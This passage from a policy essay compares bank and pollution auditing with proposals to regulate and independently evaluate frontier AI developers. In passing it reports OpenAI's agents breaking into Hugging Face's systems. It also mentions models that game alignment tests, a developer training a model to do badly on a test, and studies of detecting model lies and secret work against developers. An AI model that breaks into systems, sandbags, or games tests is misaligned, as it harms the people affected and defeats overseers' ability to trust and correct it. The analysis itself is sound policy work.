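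The pause has a clearer trigger. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same figure as a scope threshold, but the pause would use it as a temporary limit. That limit is low, since by Belfield's figures OpenAI used about twice as much compute to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

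The bill stalled in committee in a Republican Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Its prospects may have improved a little. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

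Some campaigners want red lines, meaning a short list of AI uses or behaviours that governments would forbid whatever the benefits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. The suggested red lines included bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The Sanders-Casar bill contains a similar ban on using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Red lines don't require a numerical threshold, but someone still has to determine whether a system has crossed one.

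Two leading developers have proposed mandatory government review before release, but they would give the government very different powers. Under OpenAI's plan of June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The plan therefore requires testing but sets no limit. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. This would be a real limit, but its effectiveness would depend on the tests, and Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure either recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

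### Can companies game the numbers?

Banks have long met capital ratios without reducing their risk. Under the Basel Committee's first accord, a bank needed no capital for an unused credit line of a year or less, so banks sold 364-day lines and renewed them. The second accord let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) used German loan records and found that banks systematically underreported those risks, and that the banks with the most to gain underreported them more.

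Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, criticised complex bank rules and defended simple limits. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros, he noted that the Basel rules had grown from 30 pages in the first accord to 616 in the third. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that regulators facing great uncertainty may also do better with a simple rule. Among about 100 large banks, the plain leverage ratio before the 2008 crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

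Simple limits also have a weakness. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank close to the limit can earn more by swapping bonds for risky loans. Regulators now use both the leverage ratio and risk-weighted capital ratios, partly because each makes the other harder to exploit.

AI developers could game limits too. A company might get around a cap on training compute by training several smaller models and combining them, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one that already exists. It might get around a limit on test scores by teaching a model to do badly on the test. The scope of a ban on any system with a "precursor" trait would be easier to dispute than that of a ban on training runs above a stated size. But disclosure does not remove the problem, because a bank that underreports its risks to a regulator will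 publish the same misleading figure. Gaming is a reason to choose limits carefully and check the inputs, but a weak reason to abolish them.

### Compute and the passage of time

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. A cap on it would miss models that gain ability from computing longer when they answer or from better tools, and it could restrict a huge weather-forecasting model that poses no threat. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct. He defends using compute because a regulator can know the figure before training starts, while it can still refuse permission. His argument assumes that more compute will continue to drive progress, and he concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

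Such improvements also make a fixed number go out of date. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a cap of 10²⁵ operations will allow a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations today. The cap would have to fall to hold capability steady, but a scope threshold meant to cover only the few largest developers usually has to rise, as Belfield expects. A legislator who confuses the two could move the number in the wrong direction.

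One remedy is to make the number easier to change. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the 2025 US bill on federal testing covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the energy secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. OpenAI has suggested limits on capability that rise gradually as safety techniques improve. Flexible limits are less likely to become outdated, but companies will lobby to loosen them. The 8% capital requirement for banks has lasted since 1988 partly because it is a proportion, so the amount required grows with the bank, and partly because regulators have repeatedly changed what counts as capital and risk.

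A limit can also cost more than it saves. If the safeguards in the earlier example cost $20 billion a year, requiring them would leave society $4 billion worse off. A ban would also prevent every medicine or discovery that the forbidden models would have produced, and nobody can estimate the value of those well. Supporters reply that a delay postpones most of those benefits, while some of the harms would be permanent. This argument is persuasive for a short pause but weaker for a permanent ban.

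### A maximum chance of catastrophe

A numerical risk tolerance would avoid the problems with compute by limiting the danger itself. A law could, for example, forbid a developer from running more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people. But it is hard to show that a developer has met such a limit. A company with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts that they test thousands of times, but AI developers have no comparable parts.

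*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using numerical risk tolerances to help set capability limits, then relying mainly on those limits. The 2026 proposals mostly omit such numbers. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by what it can do. OpenAI's plan would have developers explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", and leaves "severe risk" undefined.

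A tolerance could still be useful when risk estimates are very rough. If a developer's own experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 10%, and the law allows one in a million, the developer has clearly failed to meet the limit. A published number would also let elected legislators decide how much danger the public should bear, instead of leaving the choice to each company. A developer whose estimate falls just under the limit is harder to judge. Belfield suggests that developers could submit a structured, evidence-based argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. But the developer would choose the assumptions and run most of the tests, so the regulator would need someone with access to the model to check both.

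## The case for outside verification, and whether auditors report what they find

To judge a developer's safety argument, a regulator can send its own staff or rely on a private examiner. Some people think that with enough of this checking, disclosure could largely substitute for fixed limits. Companies would decide how to manage their risks and publish those decisions. Independent examiners would test the published statements, and a regulator would step in when an examiner found a serious problem. Legislators would not have to guess what amount of compute or what test score is dangerous, and the public would not have to take a company's word for anything important.

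Outside verification works only if examiners with access to a company report what they find. A large experiment in India found that auditors often did not, but it also identified a way to make them more honest.

### The three pillars of bank regulation

Banking has formally combined limits, supervision and disclosure since 2004, when the Basel Committee published its second accord. The accord has three parts, which the committee called pillars. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital ratio. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its risks and can require more capital than the minimum. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish their capital and main risks so that investors and lenders can react.

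Suppose a bank has $100 million of risk-weighted assets and $9 million of capital, which is enough for Pillar 1. An examiner finds that half of its loans went to hotels on one stretch of coast. The standard formula gives a hotel loan the same weight wherever the hotel is, so it doesn't account for the risk that one bad season could hurt all these borrowers at once. Under Pillar 2, the supervisor can tell the bank to hold $11 million. Under Pillar 3, the bank has to publish a breakdown of its loans, and its lenders may charge it more.

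New Zealand's 1996 regime required a capital ratio and public disclosure but deliberately kept supervisory review to a minimum. The Basel Committee gave supervisors a much larger role. It later required senior officers to attest in writing that their bank had prepared its Pillar 3 disclosures under controls agreed by the board, but it did not require an outside audit of the disclosures. Supervisors, who can see the bank's records, provide the main outside check.

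The accord gives only limited support for replacing limits with verification, because it kept a fixed limit. A supervisor can raise a bank's requirement above 8% but cannot exempt the bank from that minimum.

### Who would examine AI developers

A government could inspect AI developers as it inspects banks, but few officials have the expertise. Several proposals therefore rely on private examiners working under public rules. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill, arguing that most people who understand frontier AI safety work for the companies that build the models. According to the commentary, requiring independent verification would create a market for it and let engineers and security researchers build careers outside those companies. It argues that this would be better than a body run by the industry.

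The verifiers would judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. If the law does not define those bounds, each verifier will in effect set its own, and developers will be tempted to hire the verifier with the loosest ones.

A body that supervises the auditors could prevent this. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt. The board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Listed companies pay for most of it through a compulsory levy, and a government commission approves its standards. The industry could fund an AI version without controlling it, because a developer that disliked a finding could not withhold the levy.

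### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust. An auditor needs more access at higher levels and for broader audits. This might include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computers, the minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

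A level 1 auditor mostly examines a particular system. At Larkfield, the invented developer whose biology test stopped after ten minutes, the auditor could run some of its own tests but would find the fault in Larkfield's test only if the company handed over the raw transcripts. A level 2 auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole. This auditor could interview the engineers who watch Larkfield's internal AI agents and learn that their records had gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

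Levels 3 and 4 require the auditor to assume even less and to examine all relevant systems and procedures. Level 4 also requires the auditor to rule out serious deception, which would presumably mean establishing that the model it tested is the one on sale and that the company is not training another at an undisclosed site. Neither level is feasible yet.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But they acknowledge that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, much as Brash complained that a bank inspection gives only a snapshot. They want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, an audit of how a chatbot handles dangerous questions might lapse when the company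 retrains the chatbot.

Better technology may ease some disputes over access. Evaluators worry that companies will train their models on any test questions they see, and companies worry that evaluators will leak any model weights they hold. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how Google and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, addressed both worries in a test of Google's Gemini model. They first approved the code for the test, and the hardware confirmed that it was running that code. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method protected both sides' secrets, but the public learned very little, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score.

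### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Under the original system, each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution during several visits and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The board could order a plant to close if it broke the limits, and could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reporting.

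Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new system, which ran for two years. The other plants kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
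- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance, so they no longer depended on the plants for money.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Technicians also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

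Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it did not. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors.

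Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, averaged across air and water pollutants. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to a point where about 42% of plants were cleaner. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

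An example with invented numbers shows why the old system failed. Suppose a client is worth $50,000 a year to an auditor, who will lose it by reporting a violation. An auditor caught lying loses a licence worth $1 million. If someone repeats one audit in a hundred, a lie costs the auditor $10,000 on average, which is less than the client is worth. If someone repeats one in ten, the average cost rises to $100,000, and the auditor does better by reporting the violation. Random assignment leaves the auditor little to gain from lying, because telling the truth can't lose them the client.

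The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The auditors also measured plants against a fixed legal limit and reported to a regulator that could close a plant. The result is therefore strong evidence that honest auditing makes a limit work better, but weaker evidence that auditing can work without one, and it doesn't show what happens when the public is the main audience. If nobody had been able to punish the dirtiest plants, more accurate reports might not have made them any cleaner.

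### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

AI developers choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years,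 so Accenture will have much to lose if Anthropic is unhappy with it.

METR, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR still depends on developers for access, because a developer can decide not to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

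METR has acknowledged this pressure. It investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The investigators said they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

OpenAI also had a lot of control over what the investigators could examine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, answered only seven questions agreed in advance, and could not question the main model involved. Reuters reports that they received more complete transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones reported that there was too much material for three people to read, so the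 researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have much worse judgement than human researchers.

METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to its hosts. In May 2026, it concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Most auditors under Gujarat's old system behaved very differently. But researchers in Gujarat could measure the auditors' honesty only because technicians repeated the readings. Unless a second team can repeat METR's work inside a company, outsiders can't measure how much METR misses or leaves out.

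### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

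Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said returning evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but redacted confidential information as standard practice.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents, or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms apply to the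 highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's six evaluators may be too few. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. Six people who have to read a frontier developer's internal reports and also design their own tests will leave a lot unexamined. This is a good reason for them to state clearly what they did not have time to check, but it doesn't make their findings less reliable.

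METR had already begun a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

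Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping such evidence secret: some safety information could help malicious actors, and details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. After METR's report, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, added that explaining what was driving the faster research could give other developers "a roadmap". That would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

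Evaluators object that the information companies want to keep secret is often also the evidence. For instance, the amount of compute used to build a new model may be valuable to a rival and also a good clue to how capable the model will be. METR pointed out that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

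McCandlish's argument is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk. It also suits a company with rivals and shareholders, and readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell whether Anthropic applied it narrowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full text could check whether the redactions protected the public or only the company.

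Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct a company's own account. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and a figure above two seemed plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody could have established from the public report alone.

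### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from the companies' announcements, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
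| METR | Misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
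| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Critics quickly compared this with OpenAI's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired and who had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said that the company was quietly abandoning its promise.

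OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A short pilot is a reasonable way to start, and all four subjects are worth studying. But thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A regulator relying on OpenAI's published framework would need that check more than any of the others.

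The rules on what Apollo may publish are better than the rules on whom it may talk to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless Apollo confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee's warning could therefore still reach the public in outline, if the employee can reach Apollo.

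### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them three tasks, varying each auditor's size, how many questions it could ask, and how much of the model's internal workings it could see.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models with different amounts of bias. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than seeing the models' internals. This makes sense because the gap is an average over many answers, and more answers give a more accurate average.

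Another task tested whether auditors could catch a developer cheating. The auditor sent a question to a model, and the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as the real answer. Whether auditors caught this depended on how much of the model they could access. The layers closest to the input helped most, but auditors in the experiment gained access layer by layer, starting from the output, so only those with nearly full access could see them. An auditor who can see only a model's answers has little chance of catching a developer that chooses which answers to show.

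The auditor's other task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to some of the models' internal layers helped a lot, but access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies that were not in the auditor's training, more access sometimes made no difference or made detection worse, while a larger auditor still helped.

These results suggest that a developer with good reasons to protect its model's internals could sometimes offer an auditor more questions and computing power instead, but that this is a poor substitute if the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. The experiments were small, however. The models in the first two tasks were tiny compared with a frontier model, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor does not. The experiments also did not cover logs, documents or interviews with staff, which are at the centre of the dispute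 over OpenAI's assessors.

Even with full access, AI auditors would have a harder job than Gujarat's technicians, who could measure the smoke from a chimney again and expect much the same result. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argues that frontier AI has few claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute, and no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that a model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. She therefore worries that discussions of auditing assume more than the science can yet support, and wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that many researchers can debate what it means.

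Her objection is strongest for loss of control and much weaker for simpler facts. A second examiner can rerun a biology test, inspect the logs of a monitoring system, or check that a company's customer screening is switched on. A regulator could choose examiners at random for checks like these, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat some of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

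## What happened in New Zealand after 1996

For more than twenty years after 1996, New Zealand's Reserve Bank did not inspect banks' loan files or test whether their control systems worked. It relied on directors' signed attestations, external auditors and the market. This makes New Zealand the longest trial of disclosure and attestation with little official verification. Its banks did well, though possibly for other reasons. A later review found that managers at most banks told directors only that they knew of no problems.

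### How the banks did

The banks came through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unscathed, according to *New Zealand Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance* (Pancorbo and Tuya, 2017), a review for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The New Zealand authorities added in their reply that few loans had gone bad by international standards.

The banks did have trouble with their own borrowing. They depended on wholesale markets, including overseas ones, and when money there became scarce, the Reserve Bank had to make emergency loans on an unprecedented scale. The government also offered to guarantee deposits from 2008 until the end of 2011. Years of disclosure had not prevented this weakness, so in 2010 the Reserve Bank limited how much banks could rely on short-term funding. By the time of the IMF review, banks had to fund at least 75% of their lending from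 sources likely to last a year or more, such as long-term bonds and most household deposits.

Several factors unrelated to disclosure also help explain the banks' good record. Most of the banks did simple domestic lending. Four Australian-owned banks held 83% of the system's assets in 2016, and their parents could afford to support them. Before Australia tightened its rules, a parent could lend its New Zealand bank up to half of its own core capital in an emergency. The Australian regulator also supervised these groups closely and inspected them on site, with New Zealand's officials attending only as observers.

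So Australian government inspectors oversaw most of New Zealand's banking system. Disclosure may still have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of Australian supervision in the historical record. A regulator that copied the regime for AI developers could not count on another country to inspect them.

### The finance companies

Disclosure faced a harder test with finance companies, which borrowed from the public and lent the money on but were not banks. The 1996 regime did not cover them, and the Reserve Bank had no responsibility for regulating them until 2008. They raised money by issuing a prospectus, a document that described the investment and that their directors had to sign.

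Many of these companies collapsed between 2006 and 2010. Pancorbo and Tuya note that the financial crisis triggered some closures, but trace the failures mainly to earlier bad lending, loans to connected parties and poor credit management. In his speech *The effect of daylight*, Bascand (2018), then the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, also blamed the poor information that ordinary investors received. Well-known New Zealanders had appeared in television advertisements that gave a misleading picture of the risks, and financial advisers had made the problem worse.

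Courts later convicted directors of several failed companies over untrue statements in their prospectuses and other offer documents. Four directors of Lombard Finance, two of them former justice ministers, were convicted in 2012. The judge accepted that they had believed what they signed, but found that they had no reasonable grounds to believe it. Bank directors have a similar defence, so the case shows that sincere belief alone would not protect them.

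The convictions came about four years after Lombard failed, too late to help the people who had lent it money. The collapses show that a signed public document, backed by criminal penalties, could not by itself stop a company from lending recklessly. They do not prove that the bank regime was unsound, because finance companies had no minimum capital requirement from the Reserve Bank and many of their investors were inexperienced.

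### What the IMF found

Pancorbo and Tuya assessed New Zealand's bank supervision against the Basel Committee's 29 core principles. They judged it materially non-compliant with 13, largely compliant with eight and compliant with eight.

The results followed the regime's design quite closely. New Zealand was fully compliant on capital and liquidity, where it had set numerical requirements, and on disclosure. It was materially non-compliant on credit risk, concentrated lending, operational risk and internal controls, which it left mostly to directors. The Reserve Bank had kept a limit on lending to related parties but still received the lower grade in that area, partly because it did not collect enough detail to monitor the loans.

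The count of 13 shows how far New Zealand had departed from international practice, but not how much more likely its banks were to fail. Under the principles, supervisors should issue detailed guidance and verify banks' work on site, and the Reserve Bank had deliberately chosen to do little of either. *RBNZ considering IMF recommendations on NZ's financial system* (Howard, 2017) reports that the Reserve Bank's own assessment was close to the IMF's and that it did not aim for full compliance.

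A more damaging criticism was that directors had no common standard to judge their banks by. They attested that their systems for controlling risk were adequate, but the Reserve Bank had said little about what "adequate" meant. If one bank tested whether it could survive a 40% fall in property prices and another tested only a 10% fall, both boards could honestly sign the same statement, and depositors would see no difference. Pancorbo and Tuya thought that Australian-owned banks probably used Australian standards, while locally owned banks took theirs from various sources.

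The lack of standards also made enforcement harder. The Reserve Bank could order a bank to stop acting imprudently, but it needed the finance minister's consent and had few written rules it could use to prove imprudence. In practice it mostly acted after a bank had broken a specific requirement. It had much weaker grounds to act when a supervisor thought a bank's lending was becoming careless.

The Reserve Bank avoided inspections because, like Brash, it feared that close supervision would make bankers less careful. Pancorbo and Tuya suggested that the lack of inspections might itself be weakening discipline, and recommended targeted visits by officials or outside experts. The Reserve Bank already inspected banks on site for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules, so it was not opposed to inspections altogether.

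### "Largely effective"

Partly in response to the IMF, the Reserve Bank hired the consultancy Deloitte in 2017 to review how banks prepared their directors' attestations. Deloitte judged the regime "largely effective", the second-highest of four grades. It said the regime seemed to have worked since 1996, including through market turmoil, but warned that this did not guarantee it would continue to.

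The Reserve Bank refused to release the report when Vaughan, a journalist at the news site Interest.co.nz, asked for it in 2018. He complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates official secrecy, and received a copy almost a year after his first request, without the assessments of individual banks. The law restricts what the Reserve Bank can publish about the institutions it supervises, but withholding the assessments left depositors unable to find out which banks had weak systems supporting their directors' attestations.

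Deloitte interviewed and surveyed directors. The survey asked whether they had ever had cause to withhold support from their board's final attestation, and 1% said they had. Vaughan describes the result slightly differently, reporting that 99% said they had never joined their board in signing an attestation while having reservations of their own.

This could mean that banks solved their problems before the directors signed. One director had withheld support until the bank cleared up certain matters, which is how the system should work. It could also mean that directors rarely heard about problems. Most told Deloitte that bad news would reach them, but few could describe a regular process to make sure it did. Bascand said managers at most banks gave their directors only negative assurance about compliance.

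The survey therefore measured how confident directors were, and their confidence was a poor guide to compliance. When ANZ's directors took part in the review, they had been signing an incorrect statement about the bank's compliance for about three years. The bank discovered the error two years later.

Deloitte recommended more verification, but not extensive inspections by the Reserve Bank's own staff. Some of the people it interviewed doubted that attestation could deal with cyberattacks, mistreatment of customers, complacency or a gradual increase in the risks a bank accepts. Bascand agreed that managers should give directors evidence of compliance, and he proposed more reviews of single subjects across many banks. He rejected regular on-site checks because he still wanted directors and auditors to do most of the verifying.

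The experience of insurers shows the risk of leaving disclosure unchecked. Insurers had separate publication rules, and in 2017 the Reserve Bank examined how well 36 of them complied. It rated compliance as low or poor at 19 of them. Some had published incomplete or incorrect solvency figures, and anyone relying on those figures would have had trouble noticing the problems.

### ANZ's missing approval

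Banks need capital to cover operational risk, meaning losses from events such as computer failures, staff errors and lawsuits. Most New Zealand banks calculate the amount with a standard formula. The four largest could use their own models if the Reserve Bank approved them.

ANZ, the country's largest bank, stopped using its approved model in 2014. For the next four years it took the last figure the model had produced and increased it as the bank grew. ANZ mistakenly believed that the Reserve Bank had approved this method. Meanwhile, its directors kept attesting that ANZ was complying with its conditions of registration, the rules it had to follow to operate as a bank.

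ANZ discovered the error during a review of its attestation process, which the Reserve Bank had encouraged, and reported it in April 2019. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* announced that ANZ had lost its permission to model operational risk and had to use the standard formula. This raised its minimum capital for that risk by about 60%, to NZ$760 million, which implies a previous figure of about NZ$475 million. The difference of roughly NZ$285 million shows how much more capital the formula required than ANZ's own calculation, but not how much the approved model would have required.

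This penalty applied to the bank, not to the directors who had signed. Readers of the disclosure statements had little chance of finding the mistake, because a figure scaled up from an old model looks much like the output of a current one. Bascand had admitted a year earlier that even the Reserve Bank, which could read the largest banks' modelling documents, was sometimes unsure how those banks had calculated the riskiness of their assets.

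The Reserve Bank then told ANZ to commission an outside review. It was also concerned about inaccurate attestations of the former chief executive's expenses and the sale of a bank-owned house to his wife (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2019). The review, Deloitte's *Section 95*, concluded that the capital model revealed a general fault in the attestation system but that the other two matters did not.

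Deloitte found that staff had failed to confirm the approval properly, that responsibilities in the risk teams were unclear, and that people had accepted verbal assurances without asking for proof. ANZ checked its compliance with its conditions of registration every year, and in 2018 its internal auditors examined the rules covering capital models, but none of these checks caught the error. In November 2019, a second outside review found credit-risk models that ANZ was also using without approval, a mistake dating back about ten years.

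The regime had worked better in another case at the same bank. In 2017, while arranging a credit facility for a large customer, ANZ looked for proof that the Reserve Bank had approved its method of calculating capital for such facilities. It found none, although it had used the method since 2008. Two senior executives asked the Reserve Bank, which told them the method broke the rules. ANZ published the breach in its September 2018 disclosure statement, and the Reserve Bank took no enforcement action, partly because ANZ had come forward.

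In both cases ANZ had assumed for years that it had an approval, and learned otherwise only when someone checked. A director who had asked in 2015 to see the approval for the operational-risk calculation might have exposed the problem four years earlier. Having to sign gave directors a reason to ask such questions but did not ensure that they asked the right ones.

### Why some statements were better supported

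ANZ's directors signed five statements each time. The table summarises the evidence behind them at the time of Deloitte's 2019 review.

| What directors attested | Executive responsible | Support for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The disclosure statement contains all the required information | Chief financial officer | Largely sound |
| 2. The disclosure statement is not false or misleading | Chief financial officer | Largely sound |
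| 3. The bank has complied with its conditions of registration | Chief financial officer | Sound for most conditions, but less robust overall |
| 4. Lending to connected persons was not against the banking group's interests | Chief financial officer | Less robust |
| 5. The bank had adequate systems for controlling its material risks and was applying them properly | Chief risk officer | Weakest |

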